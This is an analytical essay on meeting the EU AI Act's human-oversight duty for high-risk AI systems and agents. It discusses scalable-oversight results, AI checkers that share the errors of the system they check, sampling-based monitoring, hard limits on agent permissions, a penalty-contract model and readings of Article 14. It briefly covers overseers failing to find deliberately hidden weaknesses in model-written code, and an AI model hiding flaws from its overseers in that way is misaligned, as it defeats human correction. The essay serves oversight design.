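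The size of the gap between judge and system also matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had stronger and weaker models compete in four games that represent oversight, and rated them on the Elo scale used for chess. A 400-point lead on that scale would give a chess player about 91% of the points. They estimated that oversight of a model with that lead over its overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate, but only 10.0% of the time if the overseer had to find a deliberately hidden weakness in code. A benefits system is unlikely to hide its errors on purpose, so the 10.0% figure is probably too pessimistic for most systems under Article 14, but it is still a reason not to assume that any AI checker will be adequate.

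The checker must also make different mistakes from the system it checks. In the earlier example, software flagged 80 of a system's 100 errors, and the caseworker corrected about twice as many errors as she introduced. Suppose instead that the checker runs on the same language model as the benefits system, makes many of the same mistakes and flags only 40 errors. The caseworker now corrects 24 and still introduces about 25, so she and the checker together no longer reduce the number of errors. A provider should therefore test the checker on the system's actual errors.

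Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so AI-assisted review doesn't remove the need for people. Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight allows for technological support but still requires people to monitor and intervene. If software approves an AI system's decision and nobody sees either the decision or the record of the check, the whole process is automated. Overloaded reviewers may start leaving their checks to software without permission. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, relays a report by 404 Media that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to grade its models' answers, which the company was paying humans to do.

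### Watching results instead of single outputs

An office could instead avoid wrongful overrides by no longer reviewing every claim and relying on the systemic layer that Gaube and colleagues describe, which means monitoring how the system performs overall. Monitoring needs fairly large samples when errors are rare. If a system's error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the office would have to re-examine about 1,300 randomly chosen claims to have a 90% chance of noticing, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 25 minutes each, that takes around 540 hours. The office in the example spends 375 hours on claims every week, so it could do this once or twice a year but not every month.

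Wrong refusals would continue in the meantime. At 900 claims a week, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% means nine more wrong decisions each week, or more than 200 over six months. Claimants' complaints would reveal some of them sooner, which is a good reason to make complaining easy and to count the results.

Monitoring is harder still where nobody can establish the right answer. A company that uses an agent to reject job applicants doesn't learn how the rejected applicants would have performed. It can compare the rejection rates of men and women, or let a few randomly chosen applicants through regardless of the agent's decision, but it can't look up which rejections were mistakes. When no expert can judge a system's work, sampling its outputs doesn't make them easier to check.

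### Limits on autonomy and use

The most direct response is to let the system do less, for example by having a person confirm each refusal, letter or payment. The number of confirmations has to stay small. If the agent takes 40 actions on each of 900 claims a week and caseworkers confirm every one, they have 36,000 requests to review. At 30 seconds each, that takes 300 hours, and the repetition would probably encourage automation bias. If they confirm only the two actions per claim that the office can't easily reverse, they have 1,800 requests, which take 15 hours at the same pace. They could spend several minutes on each and still save time.

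The limit should be built into the software, as recital 73 envisages, not given to the agent as an instruction. An agent without the password to the payment system can't pay anyone, whatever it concludes. The office loses some speed, but it may not be much if *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is right that agents reliably complete only short tasks at work.

A deployer can also decide not to use a capable system for some decisions. Green's proposal would bar an agency from adopting an algorithm until it produces evidence that oversight works. Keeping a system out protects people well as long as the alternative isn't worse. If the office's caseworkers get 12% of claims wrong by themselves, keeping out a system that gets 1% wrong also does harm. That comparison depends on the error rate on the office's own claims, because a high score on software tasks is weak evidence of how well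 an agent handles irregular incomes.

### A model of penalties for failed oversight

All these measures cost money, and a provider may be tempted to advertise human oversight without maintaining it. Bauer (September 2026) models whether a contract can prevent this. In the model, a provider sells work produced by AI and keeps human experts in reserve to catch its failures, but the client can't see whether the experts are competent. Their ability to step in "decays precisely when the system is good", so the problem grows as AI improves. The provider can prove its quality only by promising to pay when the work fails. The model covers these contractual penalties, not fines under the Act.

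The promised payment has to be larger than the client's loss, because the client can't prove every failure. Let θ be the probability of proving a failure when the checker and the AI system are independent. Let *s* be the fraction by which this probability falls because the two run on the same underlying model and make the same mistakes. The payment must then be at least this many times the loss:

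1 / (θ(1 − *s*))

If θ is 0.8 and *s* is 0, a client who stands to lose €10,000 needs a promise of €12,500. If *s* is 0.5 instead, the client needs a promise of €25,000. A provider without the capital or insurance to pay such a sum can't make the promise credible, and a court may refuse to enforce it. In English law, a court can enforce a payment above the actual loss unless the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client.

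Bauer makes three main assumptions about the courts:

- Contracts promise the largest multiple of the loss that the law could allow. A court enforces it in full if it accepts that maintaining human back-up is a legitimate interest, and otherwise enforces only the actual loss.
- A court accepts this only if the multiple that the market expects courts to enforce is large enough to distinguish providers with real back-up from those without.
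- Cases differ in how large that multiple must be.

These assumptions make expectations self-fulfilling. The next expected multiple is 1 + λ*F*(*m*), where *m* is the multiple the market expects now, *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough, and λ is the most that the law adds to the actual loss. With Bauer's figures for England, where λ is 3, expectations that start above 1.77 rise to 4 and the promises work, while expectations that start below 1.77 fall to 1 and no promise is large enough to prove anything. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, they can push expectations below this threshold, and restoring the cover later doesn't raise them again. Greater reliance on shared AI models also makes a collapse more likely, because it raises the multiple that clients need.

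Bauer's model shows why an AI checker built on the same AI model as the system weakens the client's protection as well as the review. Its numbers deserve little weight, because Bauer calibrated them from legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised human back-up as a legitimate interest of this kind. Bauer also calculates that the harm from a collapse can't exceed the cost of drafting the contract differently, since the parties could make the payment part of the main bargain, where the rule on penalties doesn't apply.

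A more basic objection is to the model's assumption that the quality of oversight can't be observed. Bauer thinks a regulator can verify it no better than a client can. But a deployer can plant errors among invented claims, measure how many its overseers catch, and show an authority the results. Where that is practical, it is a more direct solution than a penalty clause, and it reveals weak oversight before anyone suffers a loss.

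### Two readings of Article 14

If a provider has tried all of this and people still can't oversee its system effectively, then on a strict reading of Article 14 it may not sell the system for a high-risk use. Paragraph 1 makes no exception for systems that nobody can oversee. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* partly supports this reading. It argues that oversight must be effective even for agents, and that if reacting to an agent's behaviour isn't effective enough, the provider must also design for anticipatory oversight, which deals with risks in advance.

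*Regulating AI Agents* describes the list of abilities in paragraph 4 as naive for agents, because it assumes that an overseer can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions. On the strict reading, an agent that doesn't meet these assumptions fails the test, so the mismatch isn't a defect in the law.

The flexible reading relies on the qualifiers "commensurate" and "as appropriate and proportionate". If nobody can follow an agent in real time, a provider could argue that proportionate oversight means whatever is feasible, such as a monthly report. The draft standard's heading on the technical infeasibility of real-time intervention may support this reading.

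There is a good argument for some flexibility. If a system is wrong in 0.1% of claims, a caseworker can hardly improve its results by reviewing each recommendation. If "effectively" required her to improve individual outputs, the Act would keep the most accurate systems off the market and leave claimants with less accurate decisions. That would defeat Article 14's aim of reducing risks to people.

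The wording of paragraph 3 limits the flexible reading, under which the duty shrinks to what is feasible. The paragraph requires measures "commensurate" with risk and autonomy, so an agent with more freedom to act should have stronger oversight, and it doesn't mention feasibility. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also cites an analysis by Fink, which warns that the overseer could become a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for failures she couldn't realistically have prevented. If the duty covers only what is feasible, and very little is feasible, she would still hold the role and take the blame without being able to prevent the harm.

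The strict reading is better, as long as "effectively" means reducing harm and not reviewing every output. The system that is wrong in 0.1% of claims could then comply if the office can detect when its error rate rises and stop the system before the damage becomes serious. An agent that rejects job applicants would not comply if nobody could find its errors by checking single decisions, samples or later results. Its provider could still sell it for a more limited task, such as arranging interviews with applicants a person has already chosen.
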